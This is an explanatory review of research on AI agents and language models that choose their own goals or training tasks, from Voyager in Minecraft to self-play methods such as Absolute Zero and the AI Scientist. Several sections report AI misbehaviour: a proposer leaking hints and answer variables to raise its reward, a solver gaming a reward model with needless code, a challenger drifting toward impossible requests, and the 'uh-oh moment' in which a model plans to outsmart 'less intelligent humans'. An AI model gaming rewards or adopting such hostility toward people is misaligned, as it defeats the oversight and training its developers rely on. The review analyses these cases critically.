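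The item lists also give some idea of how diverse Voyager's goals were. In all three runs the character ended up with a full set of iron armour, a shield, an iron sword and an iron pickaxe, as you would expect from the rule about upgrading equipment. Some differences came from the surroundings, such as the cactus and bamboo from the run that crossed a desert and a bamboo jungle, and the snowball from the run in snowy country. The lists record items rather than the goals Voyager proposed, but the runs look more like local variations on one standard route through the game than like three independent ideas of what to discover.

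The researchers tested Voyager's parts by removing or replacing them one at a time. When they replaced its curriculum with one that picked each task at random from 101 items Voyager had obtained before, the number of different items it obtained fell by 93%. A random curriculum may assign a diamond sword before the character owns a pickaxe, so the drop shows that the order of tasks matters a great deal. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4 chooses well, because almost any sensible order should beat a random one. Voyager also beat a list of tasks written by a person, but that list had only ten steps and ended with a diamond, so it was unlikely to produce many different items. Wang and colleagues did not compare GPT-4's choices with a rule based on learning progress.

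Removing self-verification cut the number of items the agent found by 73%. Without the check, the program spent all four rounds on every task, even if the first attempt had worked, so it could attempt at most 40 tasks in 160 rounds. Part of the loss therefore came from wasted rounds and part from the missing critiques, and the experiment does not separate the two. The agent found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the code as when GPT-3.5 did, but GPT-4 chose the tasks in both cases. The researchers never tested a weaker model in that role, so it is unclear how much Voyager's success depended on GPT-4 choosing the goals.

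There is better evidence that the self-chosen practice was useful. The researchers put the character in a new world with an empty inventory and asked it to obtain four items they had chosen: a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a bucket of lava and a compass. With its library, Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts, averaging 18 to 21 rounds depending on the task. Without the library, it succeeded in 11 and averaged 26 to 36 rounds. AutoGPT failed every attempt on its own but succeeded in 4 of 12 with Voyager's library.

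GPT-4 proposed some impossible tasks, such as making a copper sword, perhaps by extending a pattern, since the game contained copper and swords of iron and gold. The four-round limit kept the agent from spending long on such a task. But the software then listed it with the tasks that were "too hard", and nothing in the prompt distinguished it from a task worth retrying with better equipment.

### What changes when the prompt changes

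Voyager was banned from building because it could not see the screen. When people looked at the screen and either criticised the result or split a project into small steps, it built a house and a portal to another region of the game.

*VoyagerVision* (Smyth and Suglia, 2025) replaced human observers with screenshots. It used GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model that accepts images, and rewrote the prompt that produces the goals. The new standing objective was to "build as many diverse things as possible" and to surpass every other builder in the game. The new prompt dropped the bans on building and shelters. Under its rule about interesting tasks, the next task was to be a small step forward from earlier structures, with no mention of rare resources or better equipment. The sample answer changed from a wood log to a wooden pole three blocks high.

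Under the new prompt, the agent proposed structures and completed an average of 2.75 different ones over 12 runs of 50 rounds each. It succeeded in 39% of its building tasks. The structures were simple, comparable to the poles, walls and stairs that the researchers had set it in a separate test. The prompt included the sample pole every time GPT-4o chose a task, which may account for some of that simplicity, along with the agent's limited skill.

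In the separate test, the researchers chose five structures and had the agent attempt each one ten times. The checker accepted 20 of the 50 attempts. Smyth and Suglia inspected the results and found only 18 successes, because two pyramids the checker had accepted were incorrect. Screenshots made it possible to check building tasks, but the checks were still sometimes wrong.

VoyagerVision changed the model, the input and the prompt together, but Smyth and Suglia also tested two intermediate versions that kept the old objective and the old ban. One was Voyager with GPT-4o and the fewest changes needed to make it work, and the other added screenshots. Neither matched the original Voyager at making tools. The original made an iron pickaxe in all three runs, after 21 rounds on average, while each intermediate version made one in only two of three runs, after 25 and 27 rounds. Adding screenshots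 alone made little difference.

One of the changes needed for GPT-4o was a ninth rule that making a crafting table "should be one of my first goals". The original GPT-4 prompt had no such rule. So the standing objective alone did not determine which goals came first, and when the model changed, people had to write down a priority that GPT-4 had supplied. GPT-4o's slower progress could also have come from worse code, and Smyth and Suglia suggest that a prompt written for GPT-4o might close the gap.

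### Suggesting goals to a learner

Voyager learns only by storing programs. Other researchers used language models to choose goals for a second system that learns by trial and error. This gave such systems a source of goals that made sense to people, which the learning agents of the 2010s had lacked.

*Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) describes one such method, ELLM. The agent plays Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. Codex, an OpenAI language model, suggests goals that suit the current situation, and the agent earns a reward for achieving them. In tests, 64.9% of the suggestions fitted the situation, made sense and were possible in the game, while about 5% broke the game's rules. The agent explored more as a result, measured by the number of different achievements per episode.

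Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* that ELLM can only reward behaviour that its automatic descriptions cover, because it computes the reward by comparing the suggested goal with a description of what the agent did. In their own agent, LMA3, ChatGPT proposes goals, describes afterwards what the agent achieved, and judges whether it reached each goal, all of which engineers used to do.

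LMA3 acts in a text-based kitchen, with 25 steps per episode. In the first episode it acts at random, and ChatGPT describes up to ten things the agent achieved. For the next 4,000 episodes the agent practises goals from the growing list of descriptions. After that, ChatGPT proposes larger goals and splits each into two to four smaller ones that the agent has already reached. For every goal, the agent stores the shortest sequence of actions that worked.

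After 10,000 episodes the agent had collected about 9,000 different goals, including "refrigerate the yellow apple" and "waste food". This figure counts phrases, so two descriptions of the same action count as two goals. Most of the variety came from descriptions of the agent's actions, not from proposed goals. Starting the goal proposer after episode 4,000 increased diversity only slightly, and nearly all the complex goals it produced were variations on preparing a meal, which the researchers attributed to the limited kitchen environment. Diversity increased more, and the increase lasted, when humans replaced 11 plain examples in the description prompt with 11 more imaginative ones, such as opening three containers.

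The researchers compared ChatGPT's judgements of success with human labels on 100 attempts. ChatGPT wrongly accepted about 9% of the failures and wrongly rejected about 9% of the successes. The false successes could do more harm than this rate suggests because of the rule of keeping the shortest sequence. If ChatGPT accepts a short sequence that does not reach the goal, that sequence replaces a longer one that does.

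### Judging which tasks are interesting

Learning progress, the rule that favours goals on which the agent is improving, keeps an agent from pursuing random noise but not from practising trivial tasks. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) give the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware in slightly new ways. The agent can learn each arrangement, so it makes progress and goes on practising. The researchers also argue against writing a better formula for interest, because an agent can satisfy any such formula with trivial results that differ only on the surface. They propose using a language model to judge what is interesting, because it has learned from a vast amount of text in which people describe what they find interesting or boring.

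OMNI combines the two criteria. It first weights each task by the agent's learning progress. The language model then receives a description of the game, some examples of how to choose interesting tasks, and a list of the tasks that the agent already does well. From these, it predicts which other tasks people would find interesting to learn next. OMNI multiplies the weight of every task that the model predicts to be boring by 0.001, then rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1.

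Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent is improving quickly at collecting five pieces of wood (weight 0.4) and slowly at making a pickaxe (weight 0.1). Learning progress alone would give wood collecting 80% of the practice. If the agent can already collect wood and the model classifies collecting five pieces as boring, that task's weight falls to 0.0004 and the pickaxe gets 99.6% of the practice.

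In the Crafter experiment, Zhang and colleagues mixed 15 tasks that they considered interesting with 90 boring ones and 1,023 extremely difficult ones. An agent that picked tasks uniformly at random would spend little more than 1% of its practice on the interesting ones. OMNI, with GPT-3 judging which tasks were interesting, did better than both random choice and learning progress alone, as it also did in two other simulated environments. But the boring tasks in Crafter were simple repetitions, such as collecting two to ten pieces of wood where the interesting task was to collect one. The result shows that GPT-3 can recognise an obvious repeat, but it is weaker evidence about harder judgements, such as which of two unfamiliar tasks will be worth the effort.

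A system could learn to exploit a language model's verdicts. OMNI largely avoids this problem because it rewards the learner for completing tasks, not for getting favourable verdicts.

### Letting the model write the world

OMNI's Crafter experiment used a fixed list of tasks. In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) instead had language models write each task and the simulated world in which to attempt it. Their robot is a simulated R2D2 that can move forwards and backwards, turn either way, jump or do nothing.

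The system keeps an archive of tasks that the robot has learned or failed, starting with a few that people wrote. In each cycle it picks an archived task at random and retrieves the ones most similar to it. A language model uses these to describe a new task that should be both learnable and interesting. Another model call turns the description into a program that sets up the world, updates it at each step, calculates the reward and determines when an attempt ends. If the task is to cross a bridge with moving segments, the program creates the bridge, moves the segments, rewards progress across it and ends the attempt if the robot falls. If the code does not run, the model receives the error messages and can try up to five times to fix it.

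Before training starts, a language model compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it adds nothing interesting. Faldor and colleagues compare this to a researcher who has an idea after reading a few papers and then checks the literature to see whether it is new. They note that judging an idea is often easier for a model than producing a good one. The check should catch repeats that the proposer missed because it could process only part of the archive. It is less likely to catch a mistake about what is interesting, since the proposer and the judge both learned their standards from human text.

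If the task passes, the robot trains on it by reinforcement learning, and an automatic success detector determines whether the system archives it as learned. The system tries a failed task several times before archiving it as a failure. Faldor and colleagues report that OMNI-EPIC kept suggesting new tasks and adjusted their difficulty to what the robot could do.

POET could vary only five features of its obstacle courses. OMNI-EPIC can in principle produce any task that a program can simulate, although the researchers restricted it to one physics simulator. A model also writes its reward functions, so people no longer define success for each goal. They control the system through the prompts, the first few tasks, the simulator and the robot's body.

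In the robotics study *Game On*, Zhang, Lampe and colleagues (2024) left much more of this control to people. A simulated robot arm handles three coloured blocks in a basket. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that accepts images, proposes a task using a picture of the scene, lists of earlier successes and failures, and a prompt based on Voyager's. It then splits the task into steps and matches each step to a skill on a list. If a step has no match, the software discards the whole plan, because the researchers had reward functions only for the listed skills.

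Gemini proposed harder tasks as the arm's abilities improved. When the arm had only basic skills, Gemini proposed grasping the green block, and when the arm could stack one block on another, Gemini proposed a tower of three. But in the main data collection, which had about 25,000 episodes, Gemini proposed only 27 different tasks, although it broke them down into 102 different sequences of skills. Most of the tasks involved stacking blocks or placing them side by side, and Gemini often suggested towers but never a pyramid.

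The researchers then chose three new skills for the arm to learn, building a tower, a pyramid and an inverted pyramid, and wrote a reward function for each. Training on the new data improved the arm's basic skills and taught it to build pyramids. It still could not build a tower of three, the task Gemini had proposed so often. Its failed attempts at towers had sometimes left the blocks in a pyramid by accident, which helped it learn to build one.

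## How do language models invent the tasks they train on?

Voyager's successes and failures changed its prompt but never GPT-4's weights. In 2025 several groups published methods that also train the model that proposes the tasks. Each proposal receives a reward, and reinforcement learning adjusts the weights so that the model makes more proposals like those with the highest rewards. The model therefore learns part of the criterion for selecting tasks instead of getting all of it from the prompt.

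The practical reason for having language models invent problems is that existing ones are in short supply. Developers improve the models at mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. People have to collect those problems, and the collections researchers have used range from about 2,000 problems to almost half a million. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that this effort may soon become unsustainable, and that a system that outperforms people may learn little from problems they set. The researchers trained a model, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, only on problems it wrote itself.

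### How the Absolute Zero Reasoner works

A single language model is both proposer and solver. One prompt makes it write a task and another makes it attempt one, and every change to the weights affects both roles.

All the tasks concern short Python programs. Suppose a program reverses a word and then drops the first letter, so that the input "stone" gives the output "nots". Zhao and colleagues use such programs for three types of task:

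- In a deduction task, the solver receives the program and the input and has to predict the output.
- In an abduction task, the solver receives the program and the output and has to find an input that produces it. Here "stone" and "stony" are both correct.
- In an induction task, the solver receives five inputs with their outputs and a short message about the program. It has to write a program that gives the right output for those five and for five more that it has not been given.

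The training repeats these steps:

1. The proposer receives its instructions and six earlier tasks, drawn at random from a memory, and writes a new program with one input. For an induction task it receives an earlier program instead, and writes ten inputs and the message.
2. Python runs the program. The software rejects it if it crashes or returns nothing, if it uses a banned module such as those for random numbers and dates, or if a second run gives a different output.
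3. If the program passes, its output becomes the answer key, and the task joins the memory.
4. The solver attempts the task and Python checks the answer. In an abduction task, Python runs the program on the solver's input and compares the outputs.
5. The training algorithm updates the weights using the rewards from both roles.

In Voyager, GPT-4 judged its own success. Here Python computes the right answer, so a wrong answer cannot count as a success even if the proposer and the solver share the misconception behind it. This narrows the range of tasks, since every task has to be a program that returns the same output each time.

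The instructions to the proposer still influence which tasks it invents. They specify code that requires long chains of reasoning, describe the task as an "I.Q. test" for a "test subject", and list difficulty and creativity among the criteria. The reward also influences the proposer, by changing its weights.

### A reward for tasks that are barely solvable

To score a proposed task, the software has the solver attempt it eight times. If $\bar{r}$ is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer earns

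$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The proposer earns the highest reward, 0.875, for a task that the solver completes exactly once in eight attempts. The reward falls to 0.5 for four successes and 0.125 for seven. The proposer earns nothing for a task that the solver always or never completes, and it loses a full point for a program that fails Python's checks.

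The proposer cannot know in advance how many attempts will succeed, so what training favours depends on the average reward. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of success, the average is

$$\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{propose}}] = (1-p) - (1-p)^8$$

The first term is the average failure rate. The second term subtracts the cases in which all eight attempts fail, which earn 0 instead of 1 under the special rule.

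| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Average reward for the proposer |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 |
| 12.5% | 0.53 |
| 26% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 |

The proposer's average reward peaks when the solver succeeds about 26% of the time. The average is lower for a task that the solver can do one time in eight, because all eight attempts fail about a third of the time. As the solver improves, its success rate on a task might rise from 25% to 60%, which lowers the proposer's average reward from 0.65 to 0.40. The proposer can then get a higher reward by writing a harder task. Alice had a similar incentive in the earlier self-play experiments.

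Zhao and colleagues call this a "learnability" reward and say it captures how much the model should improve by training on the task. But the formula only measures how hard the task currently is, so luck can distort it, as it could the earlier rule that favoured goals of intermediate difficulty. If a program carries out a long calculation and returns True or False, a solver that cannot follow it can guess right about half the time, and the proposer gets a reward of about 0.5 even if the solver learns nothing. Running the program twice would not reveal the problem, because the program itself is not random.

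The solver receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one, and −1 for one in the wrong format. Before updating the weights, the algorithm subtracts the average reward for the same role and task type from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation. So a proposal becomes more likely only if its reward was above the average for proposals of its type.

### What the training achieved

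Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three sets of coding problems and six sets of mathematics problems, none of them used in training. Most of the starting models came from the Qwen2.5 family, which includes a "Coder" variant specialised for programming. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of weights, and the scores are average percentages before and after training.

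| Starting model | Mathematics | Coding | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.4 → 6.8 | 28.5 → 31.6 | 16.0 → 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 3B | 18.8 → 26.5 | 51.2 → 54.9 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27.5 → 38.4 | 52.0 → 55.2 | 39.8 → 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 23.9 → 39.1 | 56.6 → 61.6 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 14B | 20.2 → 43.0 | 60.0 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 53.3 |

The two 7B models gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics although they had practised only on Python puzzles. Among the Coder models, larger ones gained more. Zhao and colleagues compare these results with models that other groups had trained on programming problems collected by people. Those models gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average, but most had started from a version that already scored 37.0, so they had less room to improve. Two of them started from Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, the same model that gained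 15.2 points through self-play, and they gained 3.6 and 4.6 points. Self-play therefore did better than training on human programming problems, but by less than the averages suggest.

The claim that Absolute Zero beats training on human problems in general is weaker. The best 7B model trained on human-collected problems, about 57,000 in total, averaged 48.6 over mathematics and coding. Absolute Zero averaged 50.4 when it started from the Coder variant of Qwen2.5 7B, but 46.8 when it started from the plain version, as the model trained on human problems had. That is nearly the same as the 46.7 of the developer's own instruction-following version, for which the developer used more than a million examples.

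Zhao and colleagues also tested how much training the proposer contributed, using the plain 7B model. When they trained only the solver and left the proposer to its prompt, the average was 45.4 instead of 46.8. The model had started at 39.8, so about four-fifths of the gain came without any reward for good proposals. The proposer's weights still changed in that version, because it shares them with the solver, but it wasn't trained to prefer some tasks over others. Removing the six earlier tasks from the prompt lowered the average more, to 43.8. Showing the model its earlier tasks and asking for something different apparently mattered more than rewarding it for difficulty. The differences are only a few points and have no margins of error, so the order of the two effects could change in a repeat.

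### What "zero data" leaves out

The phrase refers only to the reinforcement learning. Every starting model had already learned Python and mathematics from large amounts of text, much of it written by people. The results suggest that this earlier training makes a large difference, since the same procedure added 3.2 points to Llama 3.1 8B, which started out weakest, and 13.2 points to the 14B Coder model.

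People also supplied one example task, the simplest possible program, which returns its input. Before training, the starting model wrote an initial stock of tasks from that example. Zhao and colleagues say the model could have begun without the example, and one of their experiments suggests that the initial stock matters little. When they used programming problems from the website LeetCode instead, coding scores rose faster at first but levelled off at about the same point, though mathematics scores ended up lower than with the model's own tasks.

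The larger human contribution is in the design. Researchers wrote the proposer's instructions, chose the three types of task, listed the banned modules and fixed the reward formula. They also chose between versions of the method partly by the trained models' scores on outside tests, so human-written problems influenced the design even though none were used in training. People also set the standing objective, to write hard and varied puzzles about Python programs, as they did for Voyager.

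### The "uh-oh moment"

At step 132 of 500 in the Llama 3.1 8B training run, the model's reasoning before it wrote a new puzzle included a plan for an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted" Python function, with output very hard to deduce, that would keep machine-learning models guessing. The stated aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". This alarmed Zhao and colleagues, who named it the "uh-oh moment". They write that such reasoning appeared "occasionally" and in "several instances", but they give no count or rate and print only this example.

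Most of the passage restates the task the model was given. The instructions for deduction tasks ask the proposer for code whose output is hard to deduce and that will serve as an intelligence test, and the reward is highest when the solver nearly always fails. It is natural for a model writing puzzles under those conditions to write about defeating its readers. But the instructions mention only a "test subject". The model added the rival machines and the "less intelligent humans" itself, perhaps because its training text contains many stories in which machines outwit people.

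Zhao and colleagues do not report giving the same instructions to the original Llama model and counting similar passages, which could show whether the self-play caused this. They also do not report whether the trained model expressed contempt for people when it was not writing puzzles, as one would expect if it had a lasting disposition to do so. After the reasoning, the model's only action was to write a Python function.

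The episode shows that the method doesn't check the content of the model's reasoning. The rewards depend on the format of the response and on whether the solver succeeds, so training would reinforce a hostile train of thought as readily as a harmless one if both led to equally good puzzles. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the method still needs oversight, even though it needs no human-written tasks.

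### When no program can check the answer

Most subjects have nothing like the Python check. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) uses a vote instead. The proposer receives only a topic, such as algebra word problems, and writes a question. The solver answers it four times, and the most common answer counts as correct. Each attempt earns 1 if it gave that answer and 0 otherwise. The proposer earns 0 if all four answers agree, because the question was too easy, or if all four differ, because it was too hard. Otherwise it earns 1.

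Under this rule, a question on which three attempts agree earns the proposer the same reward as one on which only two agree. The proposer is rewarded for avoiding trivial and hopeless questions, but not for continuing to approach the limit of what the solver can do. The arithmetic still became harder in the samples that Chen and colleagues print, going from 563 + 247 − 189 at the start to 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111 at step 20.

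The second of these sums also shows the weakness of voting. The exact answer is about 235.7, but the printed solution rounds 3.69 down to 3 and arrives at 235. If most attempts had rounded the same way, training would have rewarded the error and penalised the exact answer. A vague question can also split the vote as much as a hard one, and it earns the proposer the same reward. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a model that keeps converging on the same wrong answer has no way to correct itself.

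For programming tasks, Chen and colleagues used tests instead of votes. The proposer writes a problem and five test cases, each with an input and the expected output. The solver's reward is the fraction of tests its program passes, and the proposer earns 1 if the program passes some tests but not all. Unlike in Absolute Zero, the model writes the expected outputs. If one of the five is wrong, a correct program passes only four tests, and the proposer earns its full reward because of its own mistake. They do not report how many of the tests were wrong.

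In models with 3 billion weights, accuracy rose on all three subjects, from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication, from 44.0% to 60.0% on linear equations, and from 32.0% to 39.1% on programming problems. A control run rewarded the solver only for the right format, to test whether the model had merely learned to present its answers properly. It reached 82.6% on multiplication, so little of that gain came from format. On linear equations it reached 55.3%, so about 11 of the 16 points came without any reward for correct answers. The reported figures are the best that each run achieved on the test set during 100 steps, so they are somewhat inflated. Absolute Zero's published comparisons include no such control, and a similar share of its gains on mathematics may come from format.

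Updating the proposer had a modest, uneven effect. Accuracy on linear equations was 60.0% with an update every five steps, 54.6% with an update every ten steps, and 56.3% with no updates. The programming results followed the same pattern.

### Rewarding the proposer for failure

*Absolute Zero* and *Self-Questioning Language Models* both give the proposer no reward for tasks the solver fails completely. Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, tried a method without that safeguard. They wanted to make a model better at following ordinary requests, where answers are better or worse rather than right or wrong. A separate reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer, scores each of the solver's replies. The proposer, which they call the challenger, receives the negative of the average score, so it earns more when the solver does worse.

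An impossible request is then an excellent move, since any reply to it will probably score badly. The three requests that Kuba and colleagues print as samples seem to drift in that direction:

- After 500 rounds of training, the challenger asked how project work differs between Montessori and traditional classrooms.
- After 1,000 rounds, it asked for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres on a single 12-litre scuba tank.
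- After 1,500 rounds, it asked for a new programming language, combining Python and Haskell, in fewer than 1,000 characters.

The challenger's instructions forbid requests that a language model cannot carry out, and building a submarine is plainly one. The solver called the project "highly challenging, if not impossible" but designed a submarine anyway, assuming that the pressure at 100 metres is about 1,000 times that at the surface, when it is about 11 times. Three samples cannot establish a trend, but they are what one would expect from the reward.

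Kuba and colleagues report that in some experiments the game eventually degenerated into "adversarial nonsense". They also found that, with one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests with Python code, whether or not code was useful, because that reward model gave such answers high scores.

They used two remedies. The first penalizes both players for moving too far from the original model's output probabilities, which discourages meaningless text that happens to produce bad replies. The second uses a frozen copy of the original model to rate each exchange on seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the request is clear and whether the reply addresses it. The software adds this quality score to both players' rewards, so both gain from sensible exchanges. With this score, the researchers found that training could continue more or less indefinitely. They also switched to a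 different reward model, because higher scores from the old one had not led to better results on the final test.

In that test, GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with the original model's. A model compared with itself would win a third of the time, because the comparison allows ties. Self-play with the quality score won 40.6% of the time and self-play without it 40.1%, while ordinary reinforcement learning on Alpaca, an existing set of requests, won 40.9%. When the researchers continued training the model trained on Alpaca, self-play with the quality score raised its win rate to 43.1%, and self-play without it lowered the rate to 40.0%. The differences are small, but they fit the explanation that the breakdowns happen because a challenger rewarded only for causing failures stops producing useful practice.

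The three methods differ mainly in who judges the solver and in what the proposer can earn from a hopeless task.

| Method | Proposer's reward | Judge of the solver | Reward for a hopeless task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Failure rate over eight attempts, but 0 if all fail | Python | 0 |
| Self-questioning, by vote | 1 if some but not all of four answers agree | The solver's own most common answer | 0 if all answers differ, otherwise possibly 1 |
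| Self-questioning, programming | 1 if the solver passes some but not all tests | Tests that the proposer wrote | 0 if no test passes |
| Language self-play | Minus the solver's average score, plus a quality score | A reward model and a frozen copy of the original model | High, except for what it loses in quality |

### Repetition and shortcuts

A proposer could also keep writing the same few tasks that reliably earn reward. Zhao and colleagues tracked this in Absolute Zero with two measures of diversity, the number of edits needed to turn a new program into the earlier ones in the prompt, and the rarity of its answer among all past answers. Both rose during training, as did two measures of the programs' complexity, although neither diversity measure was part of the reward. But a puzzle can score well on both diversity measures while exercising the same skill as the last one. The researchers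 also tried adding diversity to the reward and found no significant difference in performance.

How the system chooses the earlier tasks for the prompt seems to matter more. When Zhao and colleagues favoured recent tasks instead of drawing uniformly from the memory, they observed "potential collapse", which they do not describe further. Chen and colleagues had a model write 6,400 arithmetic problems in advance, in sets of 16, with instructions to cover a wide range of difficulty. These problems were noticeably more alike than those from a proposer that wrote one at a time and received rewards along the way, and the solver learned less from them. For algebra, even the trained proposer needed a prompt that told it to write three different problems and submit the last.

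Self-play can also narrow the range of requests a model handles well, in ways that only an outside test reveals. After further training with Kuba and colleagues' method, the model improved most on open-ended conversational questions, where its win rate rose from 28.7% to 46.3%, but it became worse on a set of requests typical of chatbot users. The researchers suspect that the challenger's orderly, well-structured requests had displaced practice on messier ones.

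Zhao and colleagues tried to make a model's self-proposed tasks harder over time by requiring about half of its new programs to call one to three earlier ones. The model often met this requirement by writing a program that called an earlier one and returned its result unchanged, which added no difficulty. They dropped the idea, though they suggest that penalizing such copies might have worked.

A second difficulty is that the proposer can pass hints to the solver. Its programs often contained comments explaining what the code did. Removing them significantly reduced performance, although it should have made the puzzles harder and the training better. Zhao and colleagues think the comments gave hints that made some otherwise impossible tasks solvable. Such hints also raise the proposer's reward, which is 0 for a task the solver never solves and 0.875 for one it solves once in eight attempts.

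Some programs even contained variables that gave the answer away, especially in tasks where the solver had to find the input. The researchers wrote software to strip these variables out, and performance fell again. One possible reason they give is that the proposer was rewarded for programs the software had altered, so it could not learn properly from the results. They also argue that a solver may learn something by reasoning its way to an answer it has already been given. They left the variables in for the final version.

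## How do AI research systems choose what to study?

When a model writes a puzzle about a Python program, a computer can work out the answer, but nobody knows the answer to a research question in advance. The question's value also depends partly on whether others have already asked it and whether anyone would care about the result. A system that proposes research questions therefore needs another way to choose among them.

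One of the best-documented examples is The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with researchers at several universities. It carries out a whole machine learning study, from the idea to the finished paper. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, published in Nature in March. Several language models do the work, and ordinary software passes the output of one to the next.

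### From a topic to an idea

The AI Scientist has two versions. In the template-based version, a person supplies a short program that reproduces a well-known training run, such as training a small language model on the works of Shakespeare. The system then looks for ideas in a loop:

1. The model proposes a batch of ideas that vary or extend the ones already in an archive.
2. For each idea it writes a title, a hypothesis and a plan for experiments. It also scores the idea from 1 to 10 for how interesting, novel and feasible it is.
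3. It searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, for up to ten rounds. The system discards any idea that closely resembles published work.
4. Once the system has selected a promising idea from the archive, the model plans up to five experiments and changes the supplied program to run them.

Like OMNI-EPIC, the system builds new ideas from an archive and uses a language model to judge what is interesting. Here the model scores its own proposals, so it will probably give high scores to ideas it already rated as exciting when it wrote them.

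The literature search is the only step in the loop that brings in outside information about an idea's worth. It can show that an idea is old, but not that a new idea is worth testing. Some ideas are missing from the literature because experts saw no reason to try them.

The researchers set the model's standing objective in the prompt, where they tell it to act as an "ambitious AI PhD student who is looking to publish a paper". Publishing a paper is a different aim from finding out something true or useful, although the two often overlap.

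The template-free version needs no starting program. Yamada, Lange and colleagues print its idea-generating prompt in *THE AI SCIENTIST-v2*. The prompt calls for "high-impact research ideas resembling exciting grant proposals", each of which should grow out of a simple question, observation or hypothesis. An academic laboratory must be able to afford the work, which must lead to a paper that a leading conference would publish. The software adds a description of the topic and a list of the ideas the model has already produced, and asks for one that is "interestingly new". The model must search the literature at least once before settling on a proposal. In later rounds it reconsiders the proposal's quality, novelty and feasibility, and refines it without abandoning the original idea.

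This prompt works much like Voyager's, and it too relies on the model's training to define "interesting". It also excludes many questions in advance, such as any that would require training a very large model, however important they are. The requirement that work start from "the provided codebase" seems to be left over from an earlier version, since the new one was meant to work without a provided codebase.

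### From an idea to an experiment

The template-free system tests an idea in four stages. It builds a simple working version, tunes the settings, runs the main experiments, and removes or changes parts of the method to find out which ones matter. Within each stage it makes many attempts, some in parallel. For each attempt, a model writes a plan and code, the software runs the code for up to an hour, and a model that accepts images inspects the resulting graphs. If the code crashes or a graph has a fault, the software labels the attempt buggy and may try to repair it. Otherwise, it may refine the attempt.

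At the end of each stage, a language model picks the most promising attempt, and the next stage starts from there. In the version Yamada and colleagues describe, the first stage allows 21 attempts and each later stage allows 12. Producing a whole paper takes between several hours and about 15 hours.

These choices can change the question being studied. The system chooses which attempts to refine based on factors such as performance figures, how training progressed and the quality of the graphs. Lu and colleagues do not include among these factors how closely an attempt still tests the original hypothesis. An attempt that runs smoothly on an easy version of the problem could therefore be chosen over one that struggles with the version in the proposal.

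### Where people chose

To test whether the system's papers could pass ordinary peer review, the team submitted three of them to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", invited papers on disappointing or unexpected results in deep learning. The organisers had agreed to the experiment, and the reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI but not which ones.

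People made choices at several points:

1. They chose the workshop and copied its theme from the official website into the prompt. The system produced about twenty ideas.
2. They changed the system prompt to favour real-world fields such as finance, agriculture and public health. The system produced about twenty more.
3. They picked three of the forty or so ideas, two from the first batch and one from the second. They looked for ideas that fitted the theme, seemed interesting and differed from one another.
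4. They had the system carry out each of the three ideas several times with different random starting points, which gave them several complete manuscripts per idea.
5. They read the manuscripts and submitted the best one for each idea.

The people who chose which generated papers to submit had also built the system. According to the statement of contributions in the Nature paper, Yutaro Yamada, Robert Lange and Shengran Hu read many of the papers to make the selection, and checked the code behind them. All three were employees of Sakana AI or consultants for it. Lu and colleagues give three selection criteria: whether the idea fitted the workshop, whether the code ran and correctly implemented the idea, and whether the formatting was right.

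Nobody edited the ideas, the code, the results or the text. Yamada and colleagues compare their role to that of a professor who looks over many students' work and decides which is ready to submit. They argue that the system would have produced similar papers without their selection if it had run long enough, and that selection only saved computing time and reduced the reviewers' workload.

That is a fair defence of the claim that the system wrote the papers, but a weaker defence of the claim that it chose its own topics. People had rewritten the prompt to steer the second batch of ideas towards applications, and one of the three submissions came from that batch. Choosing which of forty ideas to pursue is also a large part of what a professor contributes to research.

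Selection also makes the success rate hard to judge. Yamada and colleagues say they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that passes, not how often it does. UBC Computer Science's press release, *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research*, does not mention the selection and describes the whole process as happening "without the assistance of humans".

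### What the reviewers thought

The workshop reviewed 43 papers, three of them AI-generated. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, an average of 6.33, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it, but the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The other two did not meet the threshold. The team also reviewed the three papers itself and judged that one met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's.

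The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. One of the three papers was accepted, which is below the workshop's rate even though people had chosen the best manuscripts. But three papers are too few to conclude much. If each had a 70% chance of acceptance, one or none would be accepted about 22% of the time.

The successful paper was about why neural networks often handle new combinations of familiar parts badly, which is a known weakness. The system proposed that a training penalty would help by discouraging the network's internal representation from changing much between one symbol and the next. In the experiments, the penalty brought no significant improvement and sometimes made performance worse, so the paper fit the workshop's focus on disappointing results.

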